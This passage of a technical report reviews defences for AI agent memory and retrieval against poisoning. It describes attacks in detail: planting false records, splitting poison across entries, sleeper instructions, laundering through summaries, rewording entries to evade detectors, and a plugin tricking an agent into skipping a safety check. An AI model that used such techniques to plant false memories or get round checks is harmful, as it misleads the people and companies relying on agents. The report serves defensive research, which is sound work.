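A text whose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. A perplexity filter flags texts above a threshold, and is effective against poison that contains a string of unrelated words.

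A perplexity filter works poorly on agent memory because web addresses, server names and code snippets are improbable strings too, while a false fact can be a fluent sentence. When Gao and colleagues filtered by perplexity alone, the overall success rate of the attacks fell only from 62.6% to 58.6%, but the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks dropped from 94.4% to 61.3%. Direct attacks succeeded slightly more often with the filter, perhaps because it had removed correct records that would have competed with the false ones. A version that also measured how far a text departed from existing memories reduced the overall attack success rate to 30.5%, with an accuracy of 93.2%.

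These results agree with *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which lists perplexity filtering among the defences that remain ineffective against poisoned knowledge. The survey also lists consistency checks on retrieved texts, so the contradiction check's success on direct attacks may not extend to document collections.

A duplicate filter removes texts that are identical or have nearly identical embeddings. It can remove some of the five texts that PoisonedRAG plants, but it keeps one copy of each duplicated text, and that copy may be enough to mislead the model. Harmless duplicates are also common. For example, a company may store six versions of the same manual.

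### Clusters of embeddings

An attacker who plants several texts to answer the same question tends to produce texts with similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* (2025) therefore uses K-means clustering to split the documents retrieved for a query into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings, and treats an unusually dense group as a sign of poison.

*GuardRAG* (2026) tested for this pattern with three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the harmless ones, and in 862, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned documents in one group. The pattern was clearer when the store returned more poisoned documents, so it is little help against single-text attacks or MINJA.

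Those counts concern documents from known attacks. They don't measure how often harmless documents form an equally tight group, as five good articles on the same question might. K-means can't distinguish a harmless group from a poisoned one, because it divides any set of documents into two groups, even if none of the documents are poisoned.

Suspicion of a record can also build up over time. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly scores the records in a memory and treats unusually low scores as suspicious. The threshold is the mean minus η standard deviations, where η sets the sensitivity. With a mean of 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.10 and η = 2, the threshold is 0.50. A record that scores 0.40 is below the threshold, so its suspicion level rises by 0.30, its distance from the mean. Each time the record scores normally, the system multiplies its suspicion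 level by a number below 1, so the effect of one odd result fades. However, an attacker who plants many records can lower the mean and therefore the threshold.

### MEMSAD's anomaly score

Detecting poisoned entries by their distance from the rest works badly when a memory holds varied content. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, tested Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the bulk of the data. At its usual threshold, it flagged all the poisoned entries but also 96.4% of the harmless ones.

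MEMSAD measures closeness to queries instead, because the store won't return a poisoned entry without it. For each new entry c, MEMSAD computes the cosine similarity between its embedding E(c) and the embedding E(q) of every query q in H, a list of recent queries. It then averages the highest similarity and the mean similarity:

s(c) = ½ × max cos(E(c), E(q)) + ½ × mean cos(E(c), E(q))

MEMSAD also computes this score for a sample of harmless entries, 50 in the main tests. If their scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it rejects c when:

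s(c) > μ + κσ

The number κ sets how strict the detector is, and Gowda recommends 2. Suppose a new entry has similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three recent queries. The highest is 0.7 and the mean is 0.4, so the score is 0.55. If the harmless entries have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.46 and MEMSAD rejects the entry.

In a store of 200 entries, setting κ to 1 caught 80% of the poisoned entries from the InjecMEM attack but also flagged 10% of harmless entries. Setting κ to 2 caught 40% with no false alarms, and setting it to 3 caught none.

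### What the gradient argument guarantees

A simpler version of MEMSAD that uses only the highest similarity would give an entry the same score that the store uses to rank it for its closest query. The two scores would therefore have the same gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the score fastest. If an attacker slightly changes the embedding to lower its MEMSAD score, its similarity to that query falls by the same amount.

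Gowda acknowledges that this direction of the proof follows immediately from the chain rule. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if a detector's score doesn't always rise with retrieval similarity, an attacker can move an embedding along some continuous path to a higher rank and a lower suspicion score.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The embedding model produces vectors of length 1, and the attacker moves the embedding continuously.
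- The query that the attacker is targeting is the entry's closest match in the list of recent queries.
- For the averaged score that MEMSAD really uses, the mean similarity must not pull strongly against the highest one. Gowda reports that this held for all six embedding models tested.

Gowda's proof also guarantees detection under two conditions. The poisoned entry's similarity to the targeted query must exceed that of the closest harmless entry by more than κσ + η, where η is the possible error in estimating the threshold. The targeted query must also be typical of recent queries, but a user working with the attacker could prevent this by sending odd queries.

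The gradient argument concerns only the direction of a change, not whether the entry drops out of the results. With a threshold of 0.46, an attacker might lower a poisoned entry's highest similarity from 0.47 to 0.45, and the simpler detector would accept it. If the best legitimate entry for that query has a similarity of 0.40, the poisoned entry still ranks first.

### MEMSAD's test results

Gowda tested three attacks: AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM. InjecMEM needs only one interaction with the agent and plants text broad enough to match many queries. The store held 1,000 synthetic memories and returned five per query. AgentPoison added 5 entries, MINJA added 10 and InjecMEM added 15. The second column gives the share of 100 targeted queries that retrieved at least one poisoned entry.

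| Attack | Retrieved without a defence | Detected by MEMSAD | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, recent queries without the trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, recent queries with the trigger | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 40% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 20% | 0% |

MEMSAD detected none of AgentPoison's planted entries when its list of recent queries contained only ordinary ones, because the entries lie close only to queries that contain the trigger. It detected all of them when the list included queries with the trigger, but a defender would rarely have such queries before somebody uses the trigger, and by then the entry is already in the store.

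The rate for MINJA ranges from 40% to 100% across the paper's tests. Gowda attributes this variation to different sets of poisoned entries and different calibration. Some of those sets had only five entries, so each entry accounted for 20 percentage points.

The false positive rate was also above zero in a separate test of calibration. MEMSAD flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries even when the calibration queries matched the application's subject, and 95% when the queries were random. Detection is difficult because useful memories, like poisoned ones, lie close to the questions people ask.

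Gowda combines MEMSAD with two other checks and reports that together they detected every attack with no false alarms. One of the two is a watermark that the application adds to its own entries, which helps only if attackers can't get their text watermarked. Gowda says that MINJA bypasses the watermark because the agent itself stores the attacker's records, and credits MEMSAD with the perfect result on MINJA. But the same table shows that MEMSAD alone caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and the third check caught 7%, so without the watermark the combination could have caught at most 47%.

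Partial detection may not stop an attack from spreading. Gowda simulated 20 agents with a shared memory that already held five poisoned entries. With κ = 2, poison reached every agent as quickly as without a defence, though the number of later copies fell from 23 to 18.

Gowda also measured the protection that Mem0 accidentally gives by rewriting entries. Rewriting removed AgentPoison's optimised structure, and the attack's retrieval rate fell from 100% to zero. MINJA's rate fell from 14% to zero and InjecMEM's from 7% to 5%. A plain vector store remained exposed. Rewriting took about three seconds per entry. It doesn't stop the attack that Wang and colleagues designed for systems that rewrite entries.

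### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attack is a more realistic test because a detector's code and default settings are often public. Gowda simulated an attacker who knows MEMSAD's threshold and rewords the poisoned entries to lower their scores. In one set of results, all of the AgentPoison and InjecMEM entries and 80% of the MINJA entries evaded detection, and the store returned them as often as before.

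Another table in the paper shows MEMSAD still catching all of the reworded AgentPoison entries, 80% of the MINJA entries and none of the InjecMEM entries. Gowda also writes that the reworded MINJA entries still met the condition for certain detection, which can't be true if 80% of them escaped. The two sets of results agree only on InjecMEM, which evaded the detector every time. An extended version, MEMSAD+, which also looks at unusual sequences of characters, caught 40% of the reworded InjecMEM entries.

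Evasion is consistent with the gradient argument because the proof covers continuous changes to an embedding, while an attacker changes whole words. According to Gowda, the rewording changed similarities by only 0.01 or 0.02. That can be enough to take an entry below the threshold while it keeps its place in the results.

An evaded detector is an instance of CWE-1039 if the application relies on its verdict to admit records. A detector added to a memory store can therefore have this weakness, as the classifier in `save_memory` did. The store may still be safer than before, provided nobody trusts a record merely because it passed the detector.

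### Asking a language model

A language model can read an entry and judge whether it looks like an attack. Gowda gave GPT-4o-mini 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each of the three attacks. The model classified all of them correctly, including the InjecMEM entries that MEMSAD mostly missed.

| Filter | Poison detected: AgentPoison, MINJA, InjecMEM | Harmless entries flagged | Time per entry |
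|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0% | About 1.2 seconds |
| MEMSAD, main test | 100% (with the trigger in recent queries), 40%, 20% | 0% | About 1 millisecond |

At those speeds, checking a million entries one after another would take GPT-4o-mini two weeks and MEMSAD 17 minutes. Gowda suggests running MEMSAD on everything and sending only borderline entries to the language model.

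GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is largely due to how obvious the poisoned entries were. Gowda notes that they contained explicit commands, such as an order to override safety checks, and expects a language model to do worse on innocuous wording. Other results support this. PromptArmor missed about a third of the texts in Dash and colleagues' tests, and the trust filter that Sunil and colleagues tested gave dozens of poisoned records perfect trust scores.

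Gao and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check each candidate record along with its source and a summary of the existing memory. This filter reduced the overall success rate of the attacks from 62.6% to 17.8%, the best result of any single filter they tested. PromptGuard, a small classifier that Meta trained to recognise prompt injection, reduced it to 27.7%.

### Ninety-five correct alerts in ten thousand

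False alarms far outnumbered correct detections in the earlier example with PromptArmor's rates, and a detector that misses fewer poisoned entries has the same problem. Suppose a store holds 1,000,000 entries, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned entries but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
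| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 (0.94%) are correct. At one minute each, a person would need 168 hours to review them all. If the application deleted flagged entries automatically, it would delete about 105 good entries for every poisoned one, and five poisoned entries would remain.

For half the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless entry in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that good, a tester would need to run it on more than 31,000 harmless entries with no false alarms. Help Net Security's figures for Agent Memory Guard come from 15 harmless texts, and Gowda's figures for GPT-4o-mini come from 50. Gowda tested MEMSAD on 1,000 harmless entries in each of 20 trials, but the stated confidence interval includes a false positive rate of 0.4%, which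 would mean about 4,000 false alarms in this store.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same two rates, it would also flag 90 of the 95 poisoned entries but only 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 47% of the remaining alerts would be correct. In practice, two detectors that read the same text often make the same mistakes. Both would probably flag an unusual but genuine change of bank account.

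### Poison that looks harmless on its own

Some poisoned entries can't be recognised from their text alone, however good the detector is. For example, two companies might store the same sentence with the same account number for a supplier, when the number matches only one company's contract. A detector that uses only the sentence must classify both entries the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Information from outside the entry, such as the contract, would show which one is wrong.

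Background knowledge helps somewhat with public facts. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a Trust Index that assesses whether the text supplied to a model is poisoned or false. Across three language models, the index had a 73% to 81% chance of ranking a randomly chosen poisoned case as more suspicious than a harmless one (an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 to 0.81), compared with 50% for guessing. The index needed a new threshold for each model, and Giri and colleagues concluded from a weaker result on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that it also needs calibration for each subject area.

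An entry can also be harmless until a particular request arrives, as sleeper memories are. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a memory contains an instruction to send the month-end report to an additional address. The address might belong to the company's auditor, but a reader can't tell from the text.

Attackers can also split poisoned content across several entries. For example, an attacker could add one entry saying that a company has two servers for new software, another saying that the newer one is faster, and a third giving the attacker's own address as that of the newer server. Each entry looks ordinary on its own, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker.

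Gao and colleagues measured how often each kind of attack still succeeded when a filter judged records as they were written.

| Filter before storage | Direct false record | Poison split among records | Record that waits for a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Perplexity alone | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Unfamiliar words and addresses | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| PromptGuard | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
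| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Contradiction check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |

The contradiction check was the best filter against direct false records but let through far more split poison and waiting records. The instruction in a waiting record often contradicts nothing in memory. The filter for unfamiliar words and addresses did best on split poison, presumably because the attack fails once the one record with the attacker's address is rejected. The language model did best on waiting records, though nearly a fifth of those attacks still worked.

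Averaged over the filters that act before storage, 47% of the attacks with a waiting record got into memory, came up in a later search and caused the harmful answer. With split poison, the records got into memory in 39% of cases but the search didn't return all of them together. When the search did return them all, they caused the harmful answer 84% of the time.

There are too many combinations of stored records for a filter to check them all. A memory of 1,000 records contains about 166 million sets of three, and at 1.2 seconds each, GPT-4o-mini would need more than six years to read them. Once a query arrives, the filter only has to check the few records that the model is about to read together.

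## What do integrity checks and provenance records prove?

If an application kept evidence of the original entry, it can check whether the stored copy has changed, whereas a detector that reads only the stored copy has to infer tampering from the content. For CWE-471, in which an attacker changes data that the program treats as fixed, MITRE suggests either integrity checks that reveal unauthorised changes or a trusted location that outsiders can't influence. A trusted location works well for the company handbook, which the assistant only needs to read, but poorly for agent memory, because the agent writes there while it reads emails and web pages.

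### Hashes, keyed tags and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one digit of an account number changes the hash, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An application can store the hash with the record and recompute it at every read to detect changes. However, anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can edit the record can also replace the stored hash with a matching one.

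HMAC hashes the text together with a secret key, then hashes the result with the key again. Nobody can produce the resulting tag without the key. The database holds the record and its tag, and the key is stored elsewhere. A tag check would have revealed the memory files that MemoryTrap's malicious package changed, unless the package could also access the key.

With HMAC, every program that can check a tag can also create one. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so an outside auditor could verify North's records without being able to forge any.

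Either method protects only the fields that go into the calculation. For a memory record, with K as the key, the tag should cover at least these:

tag = HMAC(K, id, tenant, source, version, text)

If the tag covered only the text, an attacker with access to the database could copy a record from South's memory into North's, and the tag would still be valid. The fields also need clear boundaries. If the application joins them without separators, tenant "1" with record "17" gives the same string as tenant "11" with record "7", so the same tag is valid for both.

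*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) avoids this confusion by putting the length of the company's identifier before the identifier itself. It signs each change to a record's retrieval weight, a number that affects how often search returns the record. The signature covers the company, the record, the old and new weights, and a link to the record's history. Across 20 measured changes, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds, and each change took up about 966 bytes.

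### Four attacks on one signed record

Suppose North's memory contains this record, with a tag over all five fields:

```
id:       17
tenant:   north
source:   employee
version:  2
text:     The supplier's account is 5520.
```

Version 1 listed an account that the supplier has since closed. The attacker in the first three rows has the database password but not the key.

| What happens | Is the tag valid? | Does the application notice? |
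|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes the account number in the text | No | Yes |
| The attacker changes the source from "employee" to "handbook" | No, but it would be if the tag left out the source | Only if the tag covers the source |
| The attacker puts back version 1 with its original tag | Yes | Only if a separate log shows that version 2 is current |
| The agent summarises a poisoned web page and saves a false account number as version 3 | Yes | No |

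The restored version passes the tag check because the application signed it. To catch it, the application needs a log of current versions that the attacker can't rewrite. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. An attacker could still cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact, so the application has to keep the latest hash or version number outside the log.

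An administrator can cause the same problem by restoring a backup that contains both the old records and the old log. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agent memory, keeps the current counters outside the saved states, so restoring an old state can't make an invalid record valid again. Withdrawn records need a similar check each time the agent reads them. Shen and colleagues point out that a withdrawn company policy passes every test of its origin because the company wrote it.

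In the last row, the poisoned page never touches the database. The agent writes the false sentence, and the application signs it like any other note. The valid tag shows that the text hasn't changed since the application signed it, but not that the account number in it is correct.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, found that signatures gave little protection against an attacker who controlled an authorised writer, such as a compromised plugin. The plugin wrote notes implying that a required safety check had already been done, so that the agent would skip it. When the agent accepted only signed notes, the reworded version of this attack succeeded in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% on Llama-3.1-8B, practically the same as with no defence.

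Their own defence keeps a chained log of the safety checks the agent has carried out, and only the trusted code that runs the checks can write to it. The agent may skip a check only if the log already contains one for the same subject. None of the 300 reworded attacks on each model succeeded, and the defence blocked no legitimate skips. Searching and verifying a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds. However, a logged check never expires, even if the data has since changed.

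This works because the program runs the check itself and can record that it did. The supplier chooses its bank outside the program, so no log of the agent's actions can confirm that account 5520 is correct. False text can also reach the model without going through memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes fake tool outputs that bypass the tags on memory records.

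### What SMSR proves

*SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) combines HMAC tags with a vote among several answers. Sharma considers two attackers. The first can add records to the database but can't change or delete existing ones and doesn't have the HMAC key. The second is an ordinary user who can get a limited number of false records saved through the agent, so those records carry valid tags.

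Sharma proves that an attacker without the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag, provided that HMAC-SHA256 has its expected security and the key stays secret. In tests with 15 questions about company policy, checking the tags reduced the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found the attacker's false claim in the final answer.

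The tag covers only the text, the session ID and the time. If the database keeps the source label in a separate field, checking the tag wouldn't reveal that someone had changed the label in record 17 or restored version 1. Neither contradicts the proof, which covers only attackers who can't change existing records.

Sharma also argues that no filter that judges records only by their content can guarantee protection, since an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text that passes. The argument applies to filters that accept any fluent and relevant text, as a useful memory often has to. The theorem as stated is too broad, though, because a filter that rejects every text lets no false one through.

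For the ordinary user, whose false records have valid tags, SMSR relies on the vote. It retrieves m records, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats this n times, and a judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. If t of the m records are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is:

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from m. If one of 20 records is false and each draw takes five, p is 0.75, so each draw has a 25% chance of including the false record. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which every such draw produces a malicious answer. The chance that at least three of five answers are malicious is then 10.4%.

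| False records among the 20 | Chance that a draw includes one | Upper limit on attack success | Records to retrieve for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

In 450 trials with one false record, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (5.8% to 10.9%) is slightly above the limit. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the false record itself. This attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR.

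The proof assumes that the attacker needs three of the five answers, but the algorithm returns the most frequent label, so two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth gives a third label. If two malicious answers were always enough, the limit for one false record would be about 37% instead of 10.4%. Requiring three matching labels would make the algorithm satisfy the proof's assumption.

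The vote also depends on the judge. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a malicious one, but a company wouldn't have these for ordinary questions. If the judge could recognise a false policy on its own, the vote would be unnecessary.

SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, five for the answers and five for the verdicts. Sharma estimates that the response time would roughly double even if the calls ran in parallel. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, entirely because of the random draws. Sharma recommends a new key every 30 to 90 days, but changing the key invalidates all earlier memories, so an application has to verify and sign again any that it keeps.

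### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose North's agent reads in the handbook that the supplier allows 30 days for payment, and reads a false account number on a web page. It saves one note: "The supplier allows 30 days and uses account 9903." If the application labels the note "handbook", the false number appears to come from the handbook. If it labels the note "agent", a later reader can't tell that the note drew on either source. Even a list of both sources doesn't show which one supplied which fact.

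Agents without a memory feature also have this problem because they summarise long sessions. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that flattening the text this way inevitably destroys provenance. Developers can add a check at the point where a memory manager selects what to keep, whereas a summariser has to process everything.

The usual remedy is to give the new record the lowest trust level among its sources. Kenneth Biba described this in 1977 as a low-water-mark policy. If the handbook has level 3, an employee level 2 and a web page level 1, the combined note gets level 1. Hu and colleagues also treat the model itself as a source with the lowest level, because text in its context can influence what it writes. Everything the model writes then stays untrusted until the owner approves it. Hu and colleagues haven't built the system yet, so nobody knows how many approvals it would need.

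This rule makes memory less useful, since the 30-day term came from the handbook but is now trusted no more than the web page. Every note the agent writes while the web page is in its context is downgraded in the same way. An agent that reads outside material all day may end up with a memory it can't act on.

Louck (2026) measured this loss in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. In one test, agents had to refuse attackers' instructions but still use outside information that trusted sources confirmed. When a record's trust level could not be raised after such confirmation, average task success across eight models fell from 96% to 77%, while the attack success rate remained zero.

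An untrusted record can still be useful if the agent treats it as a claim somebody made. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) stores outside claims this way and keeps them out of contexts where the agent would act on them. In attacks on agents running GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini, the poisoned claim entered memory in 38.0% and 57.6% of cases respectively, but the attack succeeded in 2.6% and 6.2%. The agents recalled more useful information with the defence than without it.

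### What origin-bound authority proves

Louck's own system, TMA-NM, bases an entry's authority on its origin. When the agent stores an entry, a trusted program called the monitor records its origin based on the channel it came through. Statements from the user and approved tools can justify an action such as a payment, but text from outsiders can't. Anything the agent makes from outside text also counts as outside text, however harmless the wording.

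The system is meant to stop attackers from "laundering" a record, that is, hiding its untrusted origin. This can happen when the agent paraphrases the text in its own note, when a trusted tool returns text that the attacker supplied, or when the attacker plants several records that appear to confirm one another. Laundering can also happen without a tailored attack. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, used planted test claims and found a leak of this kind in its own system.

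TMA-NM treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted. Repetition by outsiders doesn't count as confirmation. The agent can use account 9903 only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm it, or if the user approves that exact payment. The approval works once and becomes void if the account or amount changes.

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a program moves from one state to another, and had a program check every reachable state of a small version. This version has three places for records, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two confirmations. It produced three results:

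- A system that decides from a record's text, or from links that paraphrasing can break, can end up in an unsafe state. The attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- Without a record of the origin at the time of writing, the system can also reach an unsafe state.
- With TMA-NM's rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states lets untrusted text cause a consequential action without the two confirmations or the user's approval.

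The first result shows that such a system can fail, but not how often. Louck extended the third result to larger memories by combining a machine-checked step with an argument by hand. A full machine-checked proof for any number of records and sessions is still missing.

The attacker in the proof controls documents, web pages, other users' messages and untrusted tool outputs, but can't forge an origin label, break the cryptography or give approval in the user's name. The guarantee therefore depends on correct labels, which depend on authenticated channels. In a test on three models, compromising one trusted source gained the attacker nothing, but compromising two independent ones made the attack succeed in 67% of trials. Origin labels also don't establish accuracy, because, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes, an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one wrong.

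Without a defence, attacks on the eight models produced the harmful action in 84% of trials when the poison was direct and 68% after laundering. With TMA-NM, the direct attack and each laundering method had 192 trials, and none succeeded. The monitor's decision took 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a language model acting as judge.

Those zeros follow from the rule, because the monitor refuses the payment whatever the model proposes. The results on legitimate actions are more informative. TMA-NM and the undefended agent both allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. With TMA-NM, every legitimate action that relied on outside information without such confirmation needed the user's approval. Louck didn't measure how often real companies have two independent sources for a routine action, and many may keep a small supplier's account number in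 only one place.

The monitor also has to identify which record supplied the account number. An agent could assemble the number from fragments in several untrusted notes, and Louck leaves tracking such values to future work.

TMA-NM restricts agents' actions but not their answers, and untrusted memories still often biased those answers in Louck's tests. If an employee asks for the supplier's account number, the assistant may reply with the false one and a note of its source. If the employee overlooks the note and pays through the bank's website, the payment bypasses the monitor.

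## Can poisoning be detected when entries are retrieved?

A check at retrieval runs after the search returns results and before the user reads anything, so unlike Louck's monitor, it can protect an assistant's answers as well as its actions.

When an entry is retrieved, a detector knows the query and the other entries that the model is about to read. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a memory containing the instruction to prioritise urgent-looking emails. The instruction is reasonable on its own, but it steers the agent towards the attacker when the inbox contains a phishing message marked urgent. The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories, often because the entries looked harmless in isolation.

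Knowing which other entries were retrieved helps a detector find poison split among several entries. A search that returns five entries leaves only ten possible sets of three to check, or the detector can read all five together.

However, the check runs on every query while the user waits. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day from five entries each, and GPT-4o-mini takes 1.2 seconds to judge each entry, as it did in Gowda's tests. The checks would use nearly 17 hours of model time a day, and even if the five checks for each question ran in parallel, every answer would arrive 1.2 seconds later. The application could save its verdicts and reuse them, but a saved verdict would not reflect the new query. The most direct test would be to neutralise one memory at a time and rerun the task, but this takes K extra runs for K memories, as Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in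 *DriftGuard*.

### Comparing the reasoning behind several memories

A-MemGuard tests whether related memories lead an agent to the same conclusion. Suppose North's agent has to pay the supplier and retrieves four records of earlier payments. In three of them, it took the account number from the supplier register. The fourth, which an attacker planted, describes a successful payment to the account in the latest email. The check has four steps:

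1. The agent's model combines each memory separately with the request and explains what it would do.
2. The model reduces each explanation to a chain of things and relations. Three chains lead from the supplier to the register to account 5520, and one leads from the supplier to the email to account 9903.
3. A judge model reads all four chains and writes a consensus plan, which here is to use the register. It then compares each chain with the plan, and the system discards any memory whose chain conflicts with it.
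4. The system stores the rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise it before acting.

For four memories, this takes at least nine short model calls before the agent acts: four for the chains, one for the plan and four for the comparisons. On EHRAgent, the health-record agent, token use rose from about 3,600 to 7,800.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on EHRAgent and on an agent that answers questions from the StrategyQA data set. They used two language models and two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded end to end and the accuracy on harmless queries, first without A-MemGuard and then with it.

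| Model and retrieval | EHRAgent: attack success | EHRAgent: accuracy | StrategyQA: attack success | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

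The reduction of over 95% claimed in the paper's abstract fits the retrieval results on EHRAgent, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but none of the end-to-end results. Up to 36% of attacks still succeeded, which is odd when so few poisoned memories got through. On StrategyQA, the end-to-end rate was higher than the retrieval rate even without a defence, so it may include wrong answers that the poison didn't cause.

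A-MemGuard cut the success rate of a MINJA-style attack from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% on Llama. The attack targeted an agent answering questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A perplexity filter barely changed the success rate. Wei and colleagues measured lost accuracy rather than a false positive rate, so it is unclear how many good memories A-MemGuard discards.

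Retrieving more memories gave the consensus check more to compare and made it stronger. On EHRAgent with Llama and DPR, raising the number of retrieved memories from two to eight reduced attack success from 42.1% to 4.3% and improved accuracy from 46.8% to 66.0%. Without such a check, extra records give the agent more chances to read poison, and Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more of them helped the attacker.

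The judge model also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a measure of distance between the chains' embeddings, which takes less compute, at least 72% of attacks succeeded at every threshold they tried. To explain why the full method works, they extracted relations from harmless and malicious agent interactions and found the two sets shared less than 1% of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sets of harmless interactions about different people and products might also share very few relations.

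Later work found two gaps. Torres and colleagues argue that the method doesn't apply to memories that store facts, because these contain no reasoning to compare. If a record contains only an account number, for example, and not how the agent found it, the judge has little to check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against FARMA, which floods the memory with consistent forged reasoning until the forgeries are the consensus. The paper proposes a competing defence, but its objection follows from how a consensus check works.

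### Answering from each passage separately

A model that reads five passages together can follow an instruction in one of them to ignore the other four. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it. The system can also put passages into small groups, which gives the model more context but lets one poisoned passage corrupt its group's answer.

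For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote among the answers from its separate runs. Free text is harder to combine, since "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total, so it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

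The majority vote comes with a certificate, a proof that the answer can't change however cleverly the attacker writes. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker controls k′ of them, which push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages out of the results. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the remaining honest passages, and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The answer is certain to stay the same if:

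v₁ − v₂ > k′

The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which isn't enough to close the gap. Sharma's vote in SMSR draws memories at random, so it limits the probability of a successful attack. RobustRAG's certificate doesn't depend on chance, but it covers only questions for which the inequality holds.

Suppose North's assistant has to choose between accounts 5520 and 9903. It retrieves five passages, and every honest passage names 5520.

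| Poisoned passages | Honest votes for 5520 | Honest lead compared with k′ | Worst result | Answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 4 > 1 | 4 to 1 for 5520 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 < 3 | 3 to 2 for 9903 | No |

With one poisoned passage, the voting rule makes the assistant give the correct number whatever the attacker wrote, but with three, it gives the attacker's number. Even one poisoned passage removes the guarantee if only one of the four honest passages mentions the account and the model answers "I don't know" from the other three, because the vote is then one to one.

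Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG in 2024 on language models that are now several generations old. They used 100 questions from each of several data sets, including RealtimeQA and Natural Questions, retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search, and let the attacker control one. The table shows results for short answers with the keyword method. "Guaranteed accuracy" is the share of questions answered correctly whatever the malicious passage contains.

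| Model and data set | Accuracy without an attack, before → after | Guaranteed accuracy | PoisonedRAG success, before → after | Prompt injection success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
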